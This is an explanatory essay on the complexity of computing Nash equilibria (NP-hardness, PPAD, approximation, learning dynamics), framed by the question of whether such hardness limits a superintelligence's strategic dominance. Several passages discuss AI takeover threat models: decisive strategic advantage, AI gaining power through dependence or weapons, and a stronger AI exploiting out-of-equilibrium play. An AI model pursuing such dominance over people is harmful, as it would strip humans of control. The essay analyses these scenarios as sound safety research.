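# Computational Hardness, the Prediction of Other Agents, and the Limits of Strategic Dominance

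## How could computational hardness limit a superintelligence's strategic power?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose, such as chess, auctions, wage talks and wars. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Game theorists often predict that players will settle into an equilibrium, but finding the equilibrium may take more computation than any player could carry out. If so, it isn't obvious why anyone should believe the prediction.

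Some people have applied this worry to artificial intelligence. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, would still be a computer, and a problem that is mathematically hard is hard for every computer. If outwitting people requires solving hard problems, perhaps even a superintelligence couldn't do it reliably. Whether that follows depends a lot on what the theorems cover.

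### A penalty kick

Take a penalty kick in football. The two players are a kicker and a goalkeeper, and each picks a side before seeing what the other does. (Left and right are the kicker's left and right throughout.) A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Let the kicker's payoff be the chance of a goal, and the goalkeeper's payoff the same number with a minus sign. For an imaginary kicker, the chances might look like this:

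| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kicker shoots left | 30% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 80% | 40% |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best result, given what the others do. If a goalkeeper always dives left, the kicker's best response is to shoot right, which scores 80% of the time instead of 30%. But if the kicker always shoots right, the goalkeeper's best response is to dive right. The kicker should then shoot left, and the goalkeeper should go back to diving left. Whatever pair of fixed choices they make, one player would do better by switching.

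The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the kicker shoots left 40% of the time and right 60% of the time. If the goalkeeper dives left, the chance of a goal is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%. If the goalkeeper dives right, it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. Now suppose the goalkeeper dives each way half the time. Then the kicker scores 60% of the time whichever side they choose. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so each strategy is a best response to the other. A set of strategies, one for each player, with this property is called a Nash equilibrium. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

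The 60% is also the game's minimax value, the expected payoff that a player in a game like this can guarantee against any opponent. Even a goalkeeper who has studied every penalty in history and knows the 40–60 split exactly still concedes 60% of the time, as long as the kicker's random choice for each kick stays secret. The guarantee holds only for the right mixture, though. A kicker who drifts to 50–50 scores 55% of the time against a goalkeeper who notices and always dives left.

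The game so far is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Now suppose a sponsor pays both players a bonus whenever the ball goes left, towards its advertising board. The players' interests now overlap a little, so each cell of the table needs two separate numbers. The game has become general-sum, which means both players can gain or both can lose. Trade, treaties and coalition politics are also general-sum, usually with more than two players. In a general-sum game, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its payoff if the opponent does something else, and one game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs for the same player.

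### Easy problems and hard ones

*Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) compares two tasks. The first is to match 1,000 medical graduates with 1,000 hospitals so that no graduate and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The second is to pick a committee of 15 from 150 employees, many of whom can't stand one another, so that all its members get along, or to show that no such committee exists.

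The first task is easier, even though the possible matchings outnumber the atoms in the known universe. A procedure by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley finds a stable matching in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of graduates. The second task has more than $10^{15}$ possible committees, and nobody knows a general method that does much better than checking them one by one.

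Complexity theorists draw the line between the two at polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are constants *c* and *k* such that it never needs more than $c \cdot n^k$ steps on an input of length *n*, and P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. Algorithms that don't run in polynomial time typically need something like $2^n$ steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

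Faster hardware does little to offset exponential growth. Roughgarden points out that if a method takes $2^n$ steps, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle a problem just one unit larger. A machine that can handle size 30, about a billion steps, would reach size 40 if it were a thousand times faster, and size 50 if it were a million times faster.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long they take to find. The committee problem is in NP, since anyone with a list of fifteen names can check whether each of the 105 pairs gets along. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

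Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are fast ways to translate one problem into another and translate the solution back. If committee problems reduce to some question about games, then any fast method for answering that question also gives a fast method for committee problems, so the question must be at least as hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel found that a question about Nash equilibria is this hard, and Roughgarden gives a short reduction for their theorem.

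Two players each name one of the 150 employees and choose to be nice or mean. When both are nice, each gets 1 if the two people named get along, 0 if they don't, and 1 + 1/30 if both players named the same person. When both name the same person and exactly one player is mean, the mean player gains 15 and the nice player loses 15. In every other case, both get 0. The question is whether this game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is at least 1 + 1/450.

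To earn that much, the players have to be nice and avoid pairs who clash. They also can't pick any one employee too often, because the opponent's best response would then be to turn mean and collect the 15. The only equilibria that pay enough are those in which both players pick at random, with equal chances, from the same harmonious committee of fifteen, so finding one of these equilibria also reveals the committee.

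A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The committee problem is NP-complete, and the translation above shows that the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least some target payoff is NP-complete too.

### What a completeness proof leaves open

A completeness proof shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others, and vice versa. It doesn't show that any of them is hard, and if P equals NP, they are all easy. Nearly everyone in the field believes that P and NP differ, but Roughgarden describes the evidence as "largely psychological rather than mathematical", because it rests on people having looked for a fast algorithm for any of these problems for decades without finding one.

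P versus NP is still open, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The analogue, VP ≠ VNP, concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, called the proof the most important complexity result of the year so far. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that theorists had considered the problem a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result makes the common belief that P ≠ NP slightly more plausible.

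A month earlier, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP that many hardness results rely on. Under ETH, 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. An internal Claude model discovered an algorithm that is faster than exponential but nowhere near polynomial. It does not refute P ≠ NP, but theorems that assumed ETH now rest on a false premise. In practice little has changed so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm in a parallel result from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store.

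The second qualification, which matters more for strategy, is that these results all concern worst-case hardness. No efficient method solves every instance, though many instances may be easy. The nice-and-mean game is a peculiar one that no negotiator will ever face. If a game is zero-sum, the same question about high-paying equilibria can be solved efficiently with linear programming, a standard technique. However, Roughgarden also observes that problems that seem to lie outside P usually take serious effort to solve even at moderate sizes.

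The most basic problem, finding any Nash equilibrium, has a separate complexity class, PPAD, because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete even with two players.

### Strategic dominance

Strategic dominance is the ability to get one's way reliably against opponents who resist. A modern chess engine has it at chess. A swindler who fools one target in a thousand doesn't, because he rarely succeeds, and neither does a salesman whose customers already wanted the product, because they didn't resist. Strategic dominance is different from a "dominant strategy" in game theory, which is a strategy that is best whatever the other players do. A player can have a dominant strategy and still do badly.

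*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a stronger form of the worry, a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. A system could win nearly every negotiation, lawsuit and election it took part in without ruling the world. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion depends on circumstances, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may require much more than destruction, because a ruler may also have to be safe from later attacks.

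An AI could also gain power without outwitting anybody. It might invent a weapon, or do so much of the world's work that people come to depend on it. A limit on strategic dominance would not prevent an AI from gaining power in such ways.

### The argument

With these terms, the case for a limit goes like this:

1. To outmanoeuvre others, an agent has to solve the games it plays with them or predict what they will do.
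2. These problems are intractable in the worst case.
3. Intelligence does not remove intractability.
4. So a superintelligence's strategic edge is bounded.

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems constrain any mind, however smart, in all computation and not only in games. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lays out a similar argument, finds each of its main premises questionable or false, and concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

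The first premise is about what winning requires, so no theorem about hardness can establish it. The best evidence is how machines have performed at games far too large to solve. A program that beats the best humans without solving the game, and without any model of its particular opponents, counts against the premise. So does any scheme for swaying an election or a market that works without a full solution. How much the game results count depends on how closely card games resemble politics.

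Most of the support for the second premise, that these problems are intractable, comes from theorems. They cover equilibria, approximate equilibria, games with hidden information, and the manipulation of votes and contracts. Some of the games are recognisably strategic. In Colonel Blotto, for instance, commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing how the others have divided theirs. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) proves that with five players, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

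Claims about prediction also need evidence beyond hardness results. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that modelling everyone in a strategic setting quickly becomes intractable, because people hold different beliefs and goals, institutions decide in complicated ways, and agents who expect a system to predict them may change their behaviour in response. This is intractability in the everyday sense, and the argument is plausible without a formal reduction. But people are not worst-case instances of a particular computational problem, so their predictability has to be measured, and it could turn out to be high or low.

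The third premise, that intelligence doesn't remove intractability, is the hardest to dispute. Complexity theory classifies problems, not solvers, so a problem outside P is outside P for everyone. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider a system more capable than large organisations of humans, but deny that it would have to be omnipotent. Intelligence can't move a problem from one class to another, but it can reveal that people had put a problem in the wrong class or misjudged how long it takes to solve. An AI did the latter for 3-SAT. Evidence about how firm the underlying conjectures are therefore also bears on this premise.

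If the three premises hold, a superintelligence falls short of perfect play. But humans fall short too, and the premises don't establish how much further. The conclusion is reassuring only if the limit on a superintelligence's play is near the human level, or if the weaker side can protect itself without matching the stronger side's abilities. The kicker in the penalty game has that kind of protection. Whether people have anything like it outside small zero-sum games is a separate question from whether equilibria are hard to compute, and theorems about what a weaker player can guarantee bear on it more directly than any hardness result.

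## Why is a Nash equilibrium hard to compute?

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, but it gives no fast way to find one. The search time depends on the method, and the obvious method is very slow.

### Two ways to search

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. In the penalty game, each player's support contains both left and right. Finding the supports is the hard part of computing an equilibrium. In equilibrium, every action in a player's support must give that player the same expected payoff, and no other action may give a higher one. With two players, these conditions are linear once the supports are known, so a computer can solve them in polynomial time. Roughgarden describes a brute-force method, support enumeration, which tries every pair of supports until one works.

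A player with $n$ actions has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, so two such players have $(2^n - 1)^2$ pairs. A computer that checks a billion pairs per second would need this long to go through them all:

| Actions per player | Pairs of supports | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about a million | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | about $10^{12}$ | 18 minutes |
| 30 | about $10^{18}$ | 37 years |
| 50 | about $10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |

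The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, is cleverer. Call an action settled if its player doesn't use it, or if it is a best response to the other player's strategy. In an equilibrium, every action is settled. The algorithm starts from an artificial point where neither player uses any action, so everything counts as settled. It then picks one action and allows it to become unsettled. From there it moves through pairs of strategies in which all the other actions are settled. At each stop along the way, exactly one action is settled twice over, because it is both unused and a best response, and this determines the next step. The walk ends when the chosen action is settled again, and the players are then in equilibrium. (All this assumes that the game has no exact numerical coincidences. Game theorists call such games nondegenerate, and almost all games are.)

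Each step of the walk is forced, and the walk never revisits a point, but it can be long. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of actions, whichever action the algorithm starts with. Such games seem to be unusual. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) describes Lemke–Howson as apparently efficient in practice. Games with random payoffs also tend to be easy. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that a large two-player game of this kind usually has an equilibrium in which each player mixes only two actions, and a search that tries the smallest supports first finds it quickly.

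A problem can be easy even if one algorithm for it is slow. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on specially built examples, but other methods solve every linear program in polynomial time. To argue that no polynomial-time method finds Nash equilibria, theorists needed a reduction from a problem they already had reason to think was hard.

### A problem that always has a solution

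A reduction from an NP-complete problem, such as the committee problem, almost certainly can't show that a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute, though it was the natural approach to try. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou give Nimrod Megiddo's argument for this in a shorter article, also titled *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*.

Suppose a fast translation could turn any committee problem into a game, and any equilibrium of that game revealed whether a harmonious committee exists. To prove that a company has no harmonious committee, someone could then translate its problem into a game and present one equilibrium. Anyone could check that it was an equilibrium and read off the answer, so every "no" would have a short proof. A "yes" always has a short proof, the list of fifteen names, but nobody knows a general way to give one for "no". Complexity theorists think the existence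 of short proofs for every "no" is almost as unlikely as P equaling NP.

This argument doesn't apply to the nice-and-mean game because the question there was about equilibria with high payoffs. We can't conclude anything about committees from a low-paying equilibrium.

What theorists needed instead was a hard problem whose solution always exists. Papadimitriou had defined a class of such problems in the early 1990s, partly with Nash equilibria in mind. Its basic problem is End-of-Line. Take a set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. The arrows can then only form paths and loops, as in this example with eight points:

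```
000 → 101 → 011 → 110
010 → 111
001 → 100 → 001 (a loop)
```

The point 000 has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a path. That path must end somewhere, so at least one other point has just one arrow. The task is to find any such point. Here 110, 111 and 010 are all correct answers.

This is trivial with eight points, but in End-of-Line the points are all the strings of $n$ bits. The input consists of two small circuits, S and P, which compute a point's successor and predecessor. There is an arrow from $v$ to $v'$ if $S(v) = v'$ and $P(v') = v$. Applying S repeatedly from the starting point leads to an end, but with 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ points, and the path may pass through a large share of them. A point's string need not indicate how far away the end is. A fast algorithm for End-of-Line would therefore have to find a shortcut through every such path by examining the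 circuits.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. It stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed version", after the argument that guarantees a second end. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and End-of-Line also reduces to it. PPAD lies between P and NP, so all PPAD problems are easy if P equals NP, but they could be easy even if P and NP differ.

### From games to paths

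Daskalakis and colleagues had to translate from games to End-of-Line and back. Both translations use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a continuous function from a square or a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

The translation from games to paths starts with Nash's proof. In the penalty game, a pair of mixed strategies is a point in a square, whose coordinates are the kicker's chance of shooting left and the goalkeeper's chance of diving left. Nash defined a function that moves each point towards the choices that dissatisfied players would prefer. For example, if both players are at 50–50, the goalkeeper concedes 55% of the time by diving left and 65% by diving right, so the function raises the goalkeeper's chance of diving left. At the equilibrium, neither player wants to change, so the point doesn't move. Finding an equilibrium is therefore the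 same as finding a fixed point of this function.

We can find a point that the function barely moves by cutting the square into tiny triangles and colouring each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a triangle's corners have all three colours, the function moves three neighbouring points in conflicting directions. Since the function can't change abruptly, it can move each of them only slightly.

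Now treat every edge between a red corner and a yellow corner as a door. If a triangle has a door and its third corner is red or yellow, it has exactly one other door. If the third corner is blue, it has no other. One can arrange the colours on the boundary so that there is just one door into the square from outside. Someone who enters there and keeps going through doors can't get back out or walk in a circle, so they must end up in a triangle with all three colours. This walk is an End-of-Line path whose points are triangles, which puts the problem of finding an equilibrium in PPAD. (With three or more players, "equilibrium" here has to mean one that is accurate to within a chosen error.)

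### From paths to games

Translating paths back into games is the harder half, and the one that shows equilibria are hard to find. It takes three steps.

The first step turns an End-of-Line problem into a function on a cube. Each point of the End-of-Line problem gets its own places in the cube, and each arrow becomes a thin tube between them. Outside the tubes, the function moves everything in one direction. Around the tubes, it uses three other directions, arranged so that all four meet only where a path ends. The function therefore has approximate fixed points only at the ends of paths. A cube is necessary because the tubes would cross in a flat square. A program can compute the function at any location by calling S and P only for nearby points, without following any path.

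The second step turns the function into a game that encodes its arithmetic. Each player has two actions, "stop" and "go", and the probability that a player chooses "go" represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players, which Daskalakis and colleagues call gadgets, have payoffs that force these numbers to satisfy an equation in any equilibrium.

The multiplication gadget has four players, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, who go with probabilities $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$. It is designed to make $Z = X \cdot Y$. Player *w* gets 1 for stopping if *x* and *y* both go, and 1 for going if *z* goes. So *w*'s expected payoff is $X \cdot Y$ for stopping and $Z$ for going. Player *z* gets a higher payoff by doing the opposite of *w*.

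Suppose $X$ is 0.5 and $Y$ is 0.6, so their product is 0.3. If $Z$ were 0.5, *w* would earn more by going (0.5) than by stopping (0.3), and so would always go. But then *z*, who wants to do the opposite, would always stop, making $Z$ 0. If $Z$ were 0.1, *w* would always stop and *z* would always go, making $Z$ 1. Every other value above or below 0.3 fails for the same reasons, so $Z$ must be 0.3, where *w* earns the same from either action. For *z* to be willing to randomise as well, *w* has to go exactly half the time. In equilibrium, $Z$ therefore equals the product of $X$ and $Y$, although each player cares only about their own payoff.

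Other payoffs give gadgets for adding, halving and comparing numbers. The comparison gadget can output anything when its two inputs are equal, and this flaw is unavoidable. If the gadget gave a definite answer for ties, we could build a game in which some player's number has to be 1 if it is at most one half and 0 otherwise. No number satisfies that, so the game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues got around the flaw by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results.

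With enough gadgets, a game can compute any function that a circuit can. Three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. Hundreds or thousands of other players compute where the function sends that point, and further payoffs make the first three players match the result. In any equilibrium, the function therefore sends the point approximately to itself, so the three players represent an approximate fixed point.

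This game has far too many players to write down as an ordinary table, since $n$ players with two actions each need $n \cdot 2^n$ payoffs. The third step reduces the number of players to three. Every player's payoff depends on only a few others, so the players can be coloured red, blue or yellow such that any two who affect each other, or who affect the same third player, have different colours. Each colour is then represented by a "lawyer", whose clients are the players of that colour. Each lawyer chooses one client and an action for that client, and the lawyer's probabilities encode those of all its clients. The lawyers would normally favour the clients with the highest payoffs, so Daskalakis and colleagues made them also play a version of rock-paper-scissors, with stakes high enough to force each lawyer to choose every client equally often.

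Together, the steps turn any End-of-Line problem into a three-player game of moderate size, and any sufficiently accurate equilibrium of that game gives the end of a path.

### Two players, and exact answers

Many researchers expected two-player games to be easier. Once the supports are fixed, the equilibrium conditions in these games are linear, and if the payoffs are fractions, there is always an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions too. Daskalakis and colleagues had earlier conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm existed. But a few months after they circulated their proof for three players, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that two-player games are just as hard. They noticed that the construction only needs to multiply a player's number by constants, not by another player's number. Multiplying two variables requires two different opponents, so without that step two players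 are enough. Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then extended the result to approximate equilibria whose error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Polynomial-time methods can already find cruder approximations for two-player games, with an error of about 0.31 on payoffs between 0 and 1, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

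Multiplication matters again when a three-player game must be solved exactly, because a player's expected payoff involves products of the other two players' probabilities. The solutions can therefore contain square roots, and some games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP, which covers the problem of finding exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations. They proved that finding an exact three-player equilibrium is FIXP-complete. If the functions may use only addition, multiplication by constants, and maxima and minima, the class shrinks to PPAD.

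Some FIXP-complete problems come from real markets. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) proves that computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three models of online advertising auctions, where software bids for advertisers with budgets or profit targets. These auctions still run all day, and the software adjusts its bids without anyone having computed the equilibrium.

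### Why zero-sum games are easier

None of this applies to two-player zero-sum games. Let $p$ be the chance that the kicker shoots left, and let $v$ be the scoring percentage that the kicker wants to guarantee. The kicker scores $30p + 80(1-p)$ per cent of the time if the goalkeeper dives left, and $90p + 40(1-p)$ per cent if the goalkeeper dives right. So the kicker has to solve this problem:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 30p + 80(1-p) \ge v, \quad 90p + 40(1-p) \ge v, \quad 0 \le p \le 1.$$

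The best solution is $p = 0.4$ and $v = 60$, the same mixture as before. Everything in the problem is linear, so it is a linear program, and a larger game adds only one variable for each extra action of the kicker's and one constraint for each of the goalkeeper's. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming have existed since the 1970s. In November 2026 OpenAI released one that is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the payoffs have. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation.

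"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, but its table would need a row for every plan that specifies a move in every position, which makes it far too large for linear programming.

The method works because the kicker can prepare for the worst. In a zero-sum game, whatever is worst for the kicker is best for the goalkeeper, so a sensible goalkeeper will do it. This isn't true in general-sum games. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare to keep going. With the payoffs that Daskalakis and colleagues use, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one dares, the darer gets 1 and the other gets −5, and if both dare, both get −10. A driver who prepared for the worst would always swerve. An opponent who understood this would dare, but would swerve if they expected the driver to dare.

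Adding a third player also removes the advantage, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The original two players still face the same problem as before.

### Choosing among equilibria

Chicken has three equilibria. Either driver can dare while the other swerves, or each can dare with probability 1/6, which gives each an average payoff of about −0.83. Each driver much prefers the equilibrium where only they dare. In general, a player who wants to get their way needs a favourable equilibrium, not just any equilibrium.

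Finding a favourable equilibrium is harder than finding an arbitrary one. Gilboa and Zemel showed this for equilibria that reach a target payoff, and it is also NP-hard to find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or one that uses a particular action. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved many such results with a single reduction. They also showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and that no fast algorithm can even approximate the highest total payoff an equilibrium can reach unless P equals NP.

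Milder requirements on the equilibrium can also change the problem's complexity. In a nondegenerate two-player game, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In chicken, the two equilibria in which one driver swerves have index +1, and the one in which both drivers randomize has index −1. For a broad class of learning processes, an equilibrium that attracts all nearby play must have index +1. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for PPADS. This class is defined by a version of End-of-Line that accepts only points where a path stops, not points where another path starts. PPADS contains PPAD and may well be larger.

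All these problems become easier if the players can coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device picks an outcome at random and sends each player a private instruction, which nobody can gain by disobeying. A traffic light does this for drivers at a crossroads. In chicken, the device could choose at random which driver dares, so that each gets −2 on average. That is worse than the random equilibrium, but a device that usually instructed both drivers to swerve would do better. Gilboa and Zemel found that the questions they had proved NP-hard for Nash equilibria can be answered in polynomial time for correlated ones.

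### Can players learn their way to an equilibrium?

Daskalakis and colleagues argue against equilibrium as a prediction in the full paper: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, adds that the theorem applies even to players with a central coordinator, which a market doesn't have.

Roughgarden argues against the idea that people are better than computers at finding equilibria. If a computer can simulate each person's decisions reasonably fast, it can also simulate a group of people reacting to each other. So if groups always reached equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria. This argument rules out only that groups reach equilibrium quickly in every game. *Technical Perspective* also notes that efficient methods exist for several restricted kinds of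 games, which researchers have studied with economic and political uses in mind.

Economists often reply that players will eventually reach an equilibrium through experience. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines this claim. It models learning as a dynamic, a rule that uses the players' current mixed strategies to determine how those strategies change next. A dynamic is locally tractable if each step takes only polynomial time, no matter how many steps it needs. Researchers have proposed dozens of dynamics since about 1950, but they know of no locally tractable one that reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. For example, the dynamic in Nash's own proof can cycle forever without reaching one.

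Some games, including two-player zero-sum games, have dynamics that converge. In other games, the dynamics converge too slowly to be useful. In a congestion game, such as one where drivers choose between roads, players who keep switching to better options always reach an equilibrium eventually. But Roughgarden describes congestion games in which this takes a number of switches exponential in the number of players, even though each player has only two options.

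In 2023, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and two colleagues proved that no dynamic converges to equilibrium in one particular game, under a strict definition of convergence. The result is narrow because the game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which the slightest change would break, and because the definition requires a dynamic to treat all equilibria in a connected group alike. Biggar and colleagues point out that converging dynamics do exist under ordinary definitions. The simplest moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium from wherever they are.

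Players can follow that rule only if they already know the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues proved a formal version of this objection. A single step of the rule gives the direction of a line that contains the equilibrium, and they found a polynomial-time algorithm that finds any equilibrium on a given line. So if the rule were locally tractable for all games, one step plus this algorithm would find an equilibrium, and P would equal PPAD. They also built another kind of dynamic, which divides the space of strategies into regions with different equilibria. If that were locally tractable, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently.

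A more general theorem covers any dynamic with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If a locally tractable dynamic of this kind existed for all games, PPAD would equal a class called CLS, which theorists generally think is smaller. The theorem does not cover dynamics whose progress is hard to measure. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that these fail too, and that a locally tractable dynamic that always converges could exist only if P equals PPAD.

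They also explain why the conjecture will be difficult to prove. A standard proof would treat the dynamic as a black box, query its next step at various points, and compute an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary could answer every query using Nash's old dynamic, which can be computed without the box, and still produce a converging dynamic afterwards that matches all the answers. The queries would therefore provide no new information, so a proof will need another approach. For now, there is strong evidence against certain kinds of learning but no general theorem.

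### Does this bind the stronger player?

All these results count against using Nash equilibrium as a general forecast of what players will do. It is less clear that they limit a player who is much better than the others. That player only needs a good response to what the others actually do, which is easy to find if the game is small enough to write down as a table. Suppose a goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time. Shooting left scores 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90% = 48% of the time, and shooting right scores 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. The kicker shoots right and does better than the 60% that equilibrium play would give. The kicker has to know about the goalkeeper's habit, but learning it is a prediction problem unrelated to End-of-Line.

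Being able to compute equilibria instantly would not make a player dominant either. A driver in the game of chicken can work out in seconds that one equilibrium is for them to drive straight and the other driver to swerve. But if the other driver has the opposite equilibrium in mind, both drive straight and crash. It would help the first driver to convince the other that they will not swerve, for example by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

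The hardness matters more when someone must choose the rules in advance and predict where everyone else will end up. A government designing a carbon market, or an AI trying to steer an economy with a single intervention, would like to compute how thousands of adapting participants will settle. In the worst case it can't, and they may not settle at all. But a planner who can observe the results and intervene again needs much less foresight.

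The difficulty of computing equilibria could even favour the stronger side. When players are out of equilibrium, at least one of them could, by definition, gain by changing strategy. If markets and negotiations rarely reach equilibrium, such opportunities keep coming up, and a player who is faster and better informed than the rest will probably find more of them. An equilibrium strategy protects the penalty kicker, but outside two-player zero-sum games such a strategy is hard to find and doesn't protect a weaker player who uses it.

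## How firm is the hardness, and does approximation avoid it?

Few players would change strategy for a tiny gain, so most predictions don't need an exact equilibrium. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the penalty kicker shoots left 45% of the time instead of 40%, while the goalkeeper still dives each way half the time. The goalkeeper could cut the chance of a goal from 60% to 57.5% by always diving left. The kicker can't gain by changing strategy, so this is a 0.025-approximate equilibrium.

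Approximate equilibria can also fit behaviour better than exact ones. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) gives the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the number of rounds is fixed, both players defect in every round in any exact equilibrium. In experiments, people often cooperate for as long as the other player does. That is an approximate equilibrium, because the best way to exploit such a partner is to defect only in the last round, which adds very little to a player's average score over a hundred rounds.

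### Equilibria from small samples

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a simple way to look for approximate equilibria. It works for the same reason an opinion poll does, which is that a sample can be accurate even when it is much smaller than the population.

Suppose each player in a two-player game has $n$ actions. We draw $k$ actions at random from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium, and each player now chooses uniformly from their own $k$ draws. A given action's payoff against the opponent's new strategy is an average over $k$ random draws, so it is probably close to its payoff against the old one. The chance of an error above $ε/2$ shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. There are only $2n$ actions to check, so if $k$ is a large enough multiple of $\ln n/ε^2$, there is some chance that all the errors are below $ε/2$, and therefore at least one sample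 with this property exists.

Players in such a sample use only actions that were best responses in the original equilibrium. Sampling lowers the payoffs of those actions by at most ε/2 and raises the payoff of any other action by at most ε/2, so no player can gain more than ε by switching.

We can't draw the sample without knowing the equilibrium, but an algorithm can test every pair of possible samples of size $k$. There are at most $n^{2k}$ pairs, so the search takes $n^{O(\log n/ε^2)}$ steps. This is quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. As Braverman and colleagues note, the search also passes close to every equilibrium of the game, so it can find one whose total payoff is nearly the highest possible.

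In the original analysis, $k$ is $12 \ln n/ε^2$. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, $k$ is about 8,289. No strategy can use more than 1,000 different actions, so the guarantee is useless at that size. The bound falls below the number of actions only when each player has at least about 11,200. With a million actions, it is about 16,579, or 1.7% of the total, so huge games have fairly simple near-equilibria, although nobody could find one by checking all the samples.

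### Cruder approximations

If a larger error is acceptable, there are much faster methods. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found one that guarantees ε = 0.5. It starts with any action for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The first player plays each of their two actions with probability one half, and the second player always plays the same one. The first player is then playing a best response at least half the time, and the second player's action is a best response to what the first player does at least half the time, so neither can gain more than 0.5 by switching.

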